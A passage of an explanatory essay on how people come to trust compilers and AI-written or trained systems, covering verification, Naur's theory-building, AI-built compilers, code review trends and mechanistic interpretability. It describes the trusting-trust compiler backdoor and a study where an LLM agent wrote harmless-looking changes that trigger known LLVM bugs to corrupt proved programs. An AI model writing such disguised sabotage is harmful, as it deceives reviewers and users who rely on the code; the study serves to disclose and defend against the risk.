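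*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to propose either a proof or a counterexample, and Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, to check it. The system settled 147 of 148 transformations, half of which were invalid. It also proved 10 valid ones on which Alive2 ran out of time. An unreliable LLM can waste time but can't produce a false verdict unless Lean or the definitions are wrong. Each check covers a single transformation, which is a much smaller task than checking SQLite.

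### Whether a proof needs readers

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to one another, use the result and catch mistakes. They said nobody will do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, and that such proofs therefore deserve little confidence.

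Proof assistants address much of this. Leroy cites the mathematician Thomas Hales, who argued that proofs checked in this way are far more trustworthy than proofs carefully checked by hand. People need to scrutinise only the small checker, and scrutinising it once covers every proof it checks. Lipton's own blog carries a mild concession in *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, a post about the Csmith study, where Ken (2019) passes on a comment that there was evidence that verification methods could improve compiler correctness.

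The objection still has force for specifications, because agreeing on one is a social process that a checker can't carry out. To settle the meaning of poison values, Lopes and colleagues had to explain the options to LLVM's developers, help them agree on one, and then help correct both the specification and the compiler.

People may never read the proofs in Liao and colleagues' system. Passing Lean's check is a good reason to trust a transformation, but nobody learns from the check why the transformation works, whereas Leroy did learn why the rules for sharing registers work.

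### The proof and the physical machine

James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). We can prove things about an algorithm or an abstract machine because we define them. A computer is a physical object, and only observation can show whether it behaves as the definition requires. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs. Hobbes made much the same distinction between geometry, whose figures we construct, and natural bodies.

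People who verify software can accept this and continue their work. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) states that no proof about a real-world artefact is ever complete. One of its listed assumptions is that the processor correctly implements Arm's official specification. In the PowerPC offset case, the definition didn't match the machine. Berger and colleagues reduced the risk of such mismatches by using Arm's published machine-readable definition of its instructions, though a chip could still depart from it.

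Fetzer is right that proof can't close the gap, but it can reduce how much we have to take on trust. Anyone who relies on an unverified compiler has to trust all of its rules as well as the processor, whereas with CompCert they have to trust only the processor and a short list of other things. The wrong-code bugs that Csmith found in CompCert came from things on that list.

### A compiler that hides a change

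In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that reading source code cannot reveal. An attacker first changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting program and deletes both changes from the source. The source is then clean, but every new version of the compiler that people build with the installed one still contains both changes.

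The developers could know every line they had written and still be wrong about the compiler they were running. CompCert is also vulnerable in principle, because its proof is about the Coq text, and an ordinary compiler for the language Caml produces the program that people run, which is the third item on Leroy's list.

David A. Wheeler proposed a check in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose we have a compiler's source and a suspect program that supposedly came from compiling that source with itself. We compile the source with a second compiler of independent origin. The resulting program will differ from the suspect program byte for byte, because another compiler made it, but it should do the same job. We then compile the source again, using this new program as the compiler. If the suspect program does only what its source specifies, and compilation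 always gives the same output for the same input, the second result will match the suspect program exactly. A mismatch means something is wrong. The check fails if the second compiler contains the same trick, but an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers.

Wheeler's check shows that a compiler matches its source, which doesn't help if the source contains a fault. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, explain how an attacker could use faults that developers accidentally left in LLVM. They studied systems that let one party prove to another that a program ran correctly. The proof covers the compiled program, so if the compiler made a mistake, the proof will be valid but about the wrong program.

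They asked an LLM agent to write harmless-looking changes for 20 such projects. One project edits signed photographs, and the agent added a faster way to adjust brightness. The new source code gives the right picture for every input, but because of a known LLVM bug, the compiled program leaves the picture unchanged when a user darkens it by 128, and only at that setting. The agent succeeded in 11 of the 20 projects, for about $40 per project. In four of its 12 successes, the program gave a wrong output, and in the other eight it failed on a valid input. A correct proof that the new source was equivalent to the old would not have revealed the problem.

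### What people know about an ordinary compiler

People can usually find out who added a particular rule to GCC or LLVM, why they added it, and when it applies. Alive2 has made it easier to settle arguments about particular rules. Berger and colleagues count more than 900 issues in LLVM's public tracker that link to the online version of Alive2.

Confidence in the whole compiler rests mostly on testing and use, and testers are still finding bugs. By Tan and colleagues' count, LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations between July 2024 and September 2026 that could plausibly affect Rust programs. Csmith eventually reached what *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) calls saturation, and people have since built other generators. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) uses LLMs to write test programs that combine features from old bug reports. It found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM,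 and developers have confirmed 106 of them.

According to Berger and colleagues, the best current practice for safety-critical software is to keep one compiler version for the whole life of a product. The engineers know that version's faults and how to work around them. Even people who prove properties of software sometimes rely on a compiler that hasn't been proved correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier that depends on Clang, LLVM's compiler for C. Its developers accept the risk because Clang is well tested and their programs use only a well-understood part of C.

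For ordinary programs, this trust seems reasonable. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with faulty and repaired versions of the compiler. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the two compiled programs were identical byte for byte. In the rest, they either had the same code or agreed on every input the researchers ran. The study covered only known bugs, so it can't show how much harm undiscovered ones do.

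When a test fails, developers can usually trace the wrong output to a particular analysis, safety check or transformation and work out what its author overlooked. In this sense they know their compiler's mechanism, even though they need tests to find out whether the whole compiler works.

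## The view that understanding is a theory in the builder's head

Developers who trace a compiler bug to a faulty safety check often know what the check was for, even if nothing in the source code explains it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is this sort of knowledge, the theory programmers build up of how their program handles some part of the world. He considered the code and its documents secondary. On this view, the people to believe about a program's mechanism are those who hold its theory. Unlike maker's knowledge, the theory can pass to people who didn't make the program, if they work closely with those who already have it.

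### Two teams and one compiler

In Naur's first case, a team he calls group A wrote a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well. Group B then had to write a compiler for a modest extension of L on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. B received the annotated source code, much written discussion of the design, and a contract for personal advice from A.

B's programmers worked out how they would add the extension and sent their proposals to A. In several major cases, they had ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed these at length, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. B finished its compiler with their help, and other programmers in B's organisation later took it over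 without A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

With B's patches, the compiler might well have compiled every program correctly. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ways fit the design. A proof of semantic preservation would therefore not have shown what was wrong with B's patches.

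His second case is a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Some programmers had worked on it since the design stage. They diagnosed faults from the annotated code and their own knowledge, and couldn't think of any further documents that would help them. Other groups ran individual installations with full documentation and guidance, and regularly got stuck on problems that the first group cleared up easily.

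These are anecdotes from Naur's own experience and that of people he knew, with no comparison group. They are good evidence that documents often fail to pass on a design, but they don't show that documents can't, since group B might have read group A's documents carelessly.

### What the theory enables people to do

Naur took his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur says that programmers with the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what the documents record:

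1. They can explain how the program relates to the world, by saying what each part of the code corresponds to and where the code deals with any relevant part of the world.
2. They can explain why each part of the program is what it is.
3. They can respond constructively when someone wants the program changed, because they see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

For instance, a programmer who has the theory of CompCert's multiplication rule could explain which C operation it handles, why it uses shifts, and how to add OpenJDK's subtraction pattern if someone wanted faster multiplication by 7.

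Naur argued that nobody could write all of this down, even in principle. The third ability depends on recognising similarities, and he thought no list of criteria could capture these, just as none could capture the similarity between two faces or two tunes. He compared this to Newton's mechanics, where someone who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration, but can't see how this applies to pendulums and planets, doesn't have the theory.

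This argument seems weaker than the cases. Students learn to apply Newton's laws partly from textbooks, which contain worked examples as well as rules. Programs can now recognise faces, although nobody wrote down the criteria. That supports Naur's doubts about rules but makes it harder to insist that only a person could have the ability.

### A compiler that no person wrote

Naur assumed that somebody had held the theory of a program when it was new. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a compiler for which that assumption is doubtful. Carlini set 16 agents to work on it, each a copy of the LLM Claude Opus 4.6 that could edit files and run programs. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code.

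Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with GCC and could compile the Linux kernel and support several kinds of processor. He specified some aspects of the design, such as the type of intermediate representation, but gave no detail on how to build the compiler. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He found high-quality compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source software, and designed new tests when he noticed a new kind of mistake.

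For the Linux kernel, he used GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it broke, the script could narrow down the fault by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Even after this, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together.

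The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as SQLite and other large programs, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But its code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, was over 60 kilobytes, well above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, it failed on some projects, and its optimised code ran slower than GCC's unoptimised code.

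Each agent session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes for their successors. Every session was in group B's position, with the code and the documents but no group A to ask. Carlini reports two problems that we would expect from Naur's first case. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Towards the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. He added stricter automatic tests, but still lists this breakage among the signs that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

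This was a single project with no comparison group, and human teams also duplicate code and break things, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Newer models may do better. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, considers it a real concern that programmers might deploy "software they've never personally verified".

People can still study the compiler's code. Willison (2026) reports on his blog that Chris Lattner, known for his work on LLVM and Clang, reviewed it and was generally impressed.

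### A translation whose builders stayed

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in the language Zig, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

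He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map Zig patterns onto Rust ones, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The agents then worked through compiler errors and failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed. The suite makes more than a million checks. It could test both the Zig and Rust versions because it is written in TypeScript.

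Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list and, in the same line, asserted that the result was correct. Zig's assertion is a function, so any code passed to it runs in every version of the program. The Rust assertion that replaced it is left out of release versions, along with the code inside it, so the released program never added the file. For some projects, the development server could then no longer update a page properly after an edit.

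Another regression came from a placeholder. The Zig code had used a formula to set the size of certain blocks of memory, but an agent put in 64, with a comment that called it a stand-in. The 64 stayed, and Bun's limit on long file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. The number and the comment were there to read in the code, but nobody acted on them in time.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to Sumner's trust in the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of Rust. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since agents checked every line and Sumner read many of them beside the originals. A translation also only has to behave like the old program, which is easier to test than whether a program has no bugs. Still, Sumner merged the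 code only after every test passed, so the tests apparently missed the regressions, and Kelley is right that passing them was weaker evidence than it might seem.

Besides relying on tests, Sumner says that anyone who understands the original Zig understands the translated Rust, because the agents kept the structure. This fits Naur's view well, since Bun's team already had a theory of the program and most of it should still apply to the translation. The agents that wrote the C compiler had no earlier program whose builders could explain the design. But Sumner works for Anthropic and is judging his own project. Only later changes to the code will show how well the team understands it.

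### What people learn when AI writes the code

If programmers build the theory by programming, people who leave the programming to AI should understand less of the result. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested something close to this with 52 developers, more than half of whom had coded for seven years or longer. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that used Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

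The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in about one trial in a hundred (p = 0.010). The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

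| How participants used AI | Average quiz score |
|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% |
| Left the whole task to it | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went on | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 24% |

The highest score suggests that people can understand code they didn't write if they make the effort. But only 26 people used AI, so few followed each pattern, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose their own pattern. Keener learners may have asked more questions. The same paper describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Here too, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations.

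Knowing a library is also different from having the theory of a program. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 programming students, came closer to testing for that theory by asking them to recall a line of code they had just submitted. Of the students who hadn't used AI, 85% recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%. Someone who can't recall any of their own program probably couldn't explain much of it, though a student could remember a line without knowing why it is there.

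*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment with a contrasting result. Developers extended code that other people had written with AI's help, and the experimenters found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing Naur's third ability. It suggests that newcomers find such code no harder to take over than ordinary code, but it doesn't show how well the original developers understood it.

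### Who reads the changes

In many teams, a second person learns about new code by reviewing it. A study by He and colleagues examined review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the team adopts them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and output per developer had roughly doubled. Review changed as follows.

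| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they caution that this measure misses problems with maintainability. The figures also do not measure understanding directly, because the developer who asked for a change may understand it well, and a reviewer may read carefully without commenting. But the share of changes that at least one other person had looked at fell from almost nine in ten to about two in three.

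In a study by He and colleagues, AI increased output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Naur's view offers an explanation, since much of what matters about old code may be in people's heads, where an AI tool can't read it. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, as He and colleagues note.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how much people review automated work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review declines as signs of automation increase in open-source projects for AI research. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

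### Programs whose authors have left

One objection to Naur is that people fix and extend plenty of software whose authors left long ago. Tests may make the authors' theory unnecessary. A maintainer who doesn't know why a line exists can delete it and see which tests fail. With a reference compiler such as GCC, developers can even check programs whose correct output nobody wrote down.

Naur answered that such a program may be dead. In his terms, a program lives while a team that has its theory controls it, and dies when that team breaks up. People can keep running a dead program and getting useful results. They discover that it is dead when they want a change and nobody can make it intelligently. A new team can revive the program by rebuilding the theory, but Naur called it "strictly impossible" to do this from the documentation alone. He added that a new team would rarely have to, because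 it would nearly always know something of the old team's theory. Even then, he expected revival to be costly and the new theory to differ from the original, perhaps in ways that conflict with the code. He advised discarding the old code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

"Strictly impossible" seems right only if the new team must recover the original theory and know that it has done so. For most maintenance, any theory that fits the code and supports good changes will do, and people can build one by reading and experimenting. Deleting a line to see what fails is one such experiment, though it reveals the line's purpose only if a test covers that line.

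Tests also don't help much in choosing between two changes that both pass, which was group B's difficulty. Each of the group's patches could have passed every test while making the next change a little harder, until the compiler reached the state that the member of group A heard about ten years later.

AI has made Naur's advice to start again much easier to follow. The Bun translation shows how quickly new code can replace old, but Sumner's team already had the theory when the agents began. A team without it would get new code just as quickly but would still have to work out what the code should do and why.

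### Readable code that nobody understands

Anyone can download the AI-written C compiler, and Carlini considers its Rust code reasonable, though well short of an expert's. A programmer can follow a function in it line by line and work out what it will do with a given input, without having to decode billions of weights.

If the programmer then wants to know why the function covers one case and leaves out another, there may be nobody to ask. Carlini chose only the general design, and the session that wrote the function has ended. The agents' notes may include a reason, but a new session would have to infer it from the same code and notes. People could explain both what CompCert's multiplication rule did and why its author wanted it. They can also read what a rule in the AI-written compiler does, but their explanation of why it is there may be a hypothesis, and with an LLM they have to infer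 the procedure as well.

So a person who can read every line of a program may still lack all three of Naur's abilities. Having a human author doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the program either, as the later state of group B's compiler showed. Someone can acquire the abilities later by studying the code, as Lattner began to do, but until then there may be no one who understands a program of 100,000 readable lines.

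## The view that a trained network must be studied like a natural object

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a computer program design an electronic circuit, then had to experiment on the circuit to find out which parts mattered. Many interpretability researchers think the developers of a trained network are in the same position. These researchers think that when a search process has produced a system, even the people who ran the search have to investigate it, much as biologists investigate an organism.

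### A circuit that nobody designed

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that had to tell apart two tones, at about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of many small cells whose functions and connections people can change by loading new settings. The circuit occupied a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

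The task would have been easy with a clock to time the incoming waves, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat. Many people thought 100 such cells couldn't do the job on their own.

Thompson's program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The highest-scoring string went unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by combining strings, favouring those with good scores, and flipping two or three random bits in each new string. None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it without visible error. The run took two to three weeks.

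Thompson wrote the score and the rule for making new strings, just as the developers of an LLM write its training objective and update rule, but nobody wrote the resulting procedure in either case.

Thompson first traced every wiring path that led to the output and found that about half the cells had no such path, so they apparently couldn't matter. He then had a program pick cells at random, fix each one's output at 0 or 1, and leave it fixed if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells, but some of these had no path to the output. One sent its result to no other cell, yet the circuit worked much worse when he fixed that result. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

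Thompson's first tests also missed the effect of the cells in the top left corner. Fixing a single cell there did too little harm for the program to detect, but fixing all of them made a clear difference. He had to repeat those tests by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. It became unreliable when Thompson put a light bulb next to the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same settings into another part of the chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%.

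Later experiments explained some of this. The puzzling cells lie beside signal paths whose exact delays matter, so they probably adjust the timing. But a simulation of the circuit failed to distinguish the tones, and so did a copy built from separate chips. The experimenters could only guess how the original kept track of the length of a pulse.

Thompson's wiring diagram left out physical effects that his circuit relied on, but a neural network's weights and arithmetic include essentially everything that determines its output. Interpretability researchers therefore have to look only for the algorithm, not for hidden effects such as electromagnetic coupling.

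### Experiments on a mathematical object

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call mechanistic interpretability "the strange science". They compare a trained network, whose procedure nobody designed, to the weather, because the behaviour of both is easy to observe but not to explain. They conclude that researchers should study networks as natural scientists study the world, by making observations, proposing conjectures and trying to refute them.

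Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science because the objects it studies are both artificial and purely mathematical. Physicists observe nature and look for mathematics to describe it, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and have to make observations to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe at will, but who might still be unable to explain a storm.

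Leroy could prove things about his compiler, CompCert, because he had the text of its rules and an exact statement of what each pass had to preserve. A trained network is also a mathematical object, but nobody has a short statement of its procedure to prove anything about, and experiments are a way to find one.

Researchers may fail to find an explanation of a trained network that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning those that do well on new inputs. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that the field would be intractable without it. Thompson's circuit gives some reason for doubt, because the search that produced it found a timing method that skilled experimenters couldn't explain. The successes with neural networks give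 some reason for optimism, though researchers have naturally had most success with simple cases.

### How it could work and how it does

These researchers want a mechanistic explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take their account of such explanations from philosophers of science, including Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. On this account, people explain a phenomenon by identifying the mechanism that produces it. McCoy and colleagues' finding about GPT-4's counting doesn't qualify, because it describes a regularity without identifying which parts of the model produce it. With a mechanistic explanation, people can predict what would happen if a part changed, which also makes the explanation useful for controlling the system.

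Craver distinguished between how a thing could work and how it actually works. Thompson suggested that electromagnetic coupling might explain how his chip worked, but he would have needed further experiments to show that it did. Similarly, someone might propose that an LLM adds 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This procedure gives the right answer, so the model could work that way, but many other procedures give the same answer.

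Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the model's. The two small networks for exclusive-or show why the second standard is stricter. A description of network A's procedure gives the right output for network B on all four inputs, but it misdescribes B's procedure because B's hidden units detect different things.

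Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how close the match has to be depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate larger errors than someone who wants to guarantee its safety.

### Testing a mechanism hypothesis

Suppose a researcher receives a network that computes exclusive-or and wants to know how it does so. The researcher runs it on the four possible inputs and records the activations of the hidden units. If *h*₁ is on whenever at least one input is on, and *h*₂ is on only when both are, the obvious hypothesis is that the network uses procedure A.

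These recordings don't show that the network uses either unit. The network might have a third hidden unit that is also on whenever both inputs are, but whose weight into the final unit is zero. In the recordings, this unit would look just as important as *h*₂. The researcher could read the weight in a network this small, but in a large one, a unit can affect the output through a huge number of paths.

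So the researcher derives predictions from the hypothesis and intervenes. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part by, for example, setting its activation to zero. Thompson did much the same when he fixed the output of a cell. Another is to swap activations, by running the network on one input and replacing some of its activations with the ones it had on another input. Researchers often call this activation patching. In B, *h*₂ is on only when the second input is on and the first is off, so procedures A and B lead to different predictions:

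| Intervention | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 1, with h₂ set to 0 | Answer changes from 0 to 1 | Answer stays 0 |
| Inputs 0 and 1, with h₂ set to 0 | Answer stays 1 | Answer changes from 1 to 0 |
| Inputs 1 and 0, with h₂ copied from the run on 1 and 1 | Answer changes from 1 to 0 | Answer stays 1 |

Ablation alone can be misleading. In network A, *h*₁ detects that at least one input is on. Setting it to zero makes the network answer 0 to everything, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that *h*₁ computes exclusive-or. The researcher can test this by giving the network 1 and 0 and copying in the value of *h*₁ from the run on 1 and 1. If *h*₁ computed exclusive-or, it would be off in the run on 1 and 1, and the answer would change to 0. But *h*₁ is on in both runs, so the answer stays 1.

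Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that a set of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Recording the activations tests the first condition, and ablating them tests the second. To test the third, the researcher swaps in activations for a property that the input lacks and checks whether the model responds as if the input had it.

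The researcher should also look for cases where the hypothesis fails. Williams and colleagues recommend studying how a model behaves in unusual cases and how it breaks down, since different algorithms often fail in different ways. For exclusive-or, the researcher could use inputs of 0.5, because A and B give different outputs for them. Researchers can also test a method on networks whose mechanism they already know, to see whether it would detect a false hypothesis.

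### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known success of this approach involves clock-face addition, the task of the small network that Sharkey and colleagues cite. Mathematicians call this addition modulo *p*, where *p* is the number of hours on the clock, numbered from 0. On a clock with 7 hours, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 is one hour more than a full turn.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

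Nanda and colleagues hypothesize that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a clock with 7 hours, each hour is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. Their sum is 411.4°, which is the same direction as 51.4°, the angle for 1.

The network doesn't store angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

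cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

For 3 and 5, the right-hand side is (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score and picks the highest:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each whole number *k* is a frequency. With *k* = 1, each hour is one step round the clock, and with *k* = 2, it is two. The cosine of zero is 1, the highest value a cosine can have, and the angle is zero when *c* is the right answer. In the real network, each cosine also has its own weight, which the formula leaves out. For 3 + 5 on the 7-hour clock, the scores are:

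| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 more than its neighbours on the clock. Other frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so when the network adds the scores from all three frequencies, the margin grows to 3.5.

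A single frequency is even less useful with 113 hours, since the margin would be only about 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full turn. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the same wrong answer totals only about 1.4, while the right one totals 5.

### The evidence for rotation

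Nanda and colleagues first found the waves by observation. They took the numbers the network uses to represent its inputs and broke them into waves with a Fourier transform. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used only 5 of those. Random numbers would be very unlikely to show this pattern.

They then checked the steps. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers were almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues followed these weights back to the neurons and found the sines and cosines of the summed angles, as the hypothesis predicts. These accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair, and the cosine formula explained 95% of their variation with five fitted numbers.

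Individual neurons also fitted the hypothesis, though less completely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation.

Finally, they used ablation. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's loss (the L in the training formula, where lower is better) rose significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. In another test, they removed the ten waves from what the neurons passed on, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

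The 70% fall in loss made little practical difference, because the loss was already only about 0.00000024 and the network gave the correct answer nearly all the probability both before and after. The result still matters, because Nanda and colleagues removed everything that was unnecessary under their hypothesis and the network performed no worse. Their claim to have "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm is a little strong, as 79 neurons didn't fit the simple formula well and about 5% of the variation in the scores remained unexplained. But several kinds of evidence agree, and together they are about as good as the evidence for a mechanism hypothesis gets.

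The hypothesis also helped explain the network's sudden improvement during training, which it wasn't designed to do. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well they performed without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use rotation. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied increasingly on rotation, though its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. Anyone who watched only the network's answers would have thought it learned to add all at once.

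### The wrong kind of wave

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model trained to add numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to qualitatively different procedures, including one that researchers nicknamed "pizza".

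Networks can also learn to multiply modulo *p*. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers studying these networks had used the wrong Fourier transform. The usual one takes the numbers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which suits addition. For multiplication, the numbers should be in the order produced by repeatedly multiplying by a suitable fixed number. Under the usual transform, every frequency seemed to matter, so the procedure looked different from the one for addition and much harder to interpret.

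On the 7-hour clock, for example, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before returning to 1. If we count positions from zero, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions and look up the number at position 5, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, or 5 on the clock. Mathematicians call a number's position in such a list its discrete logarithm.

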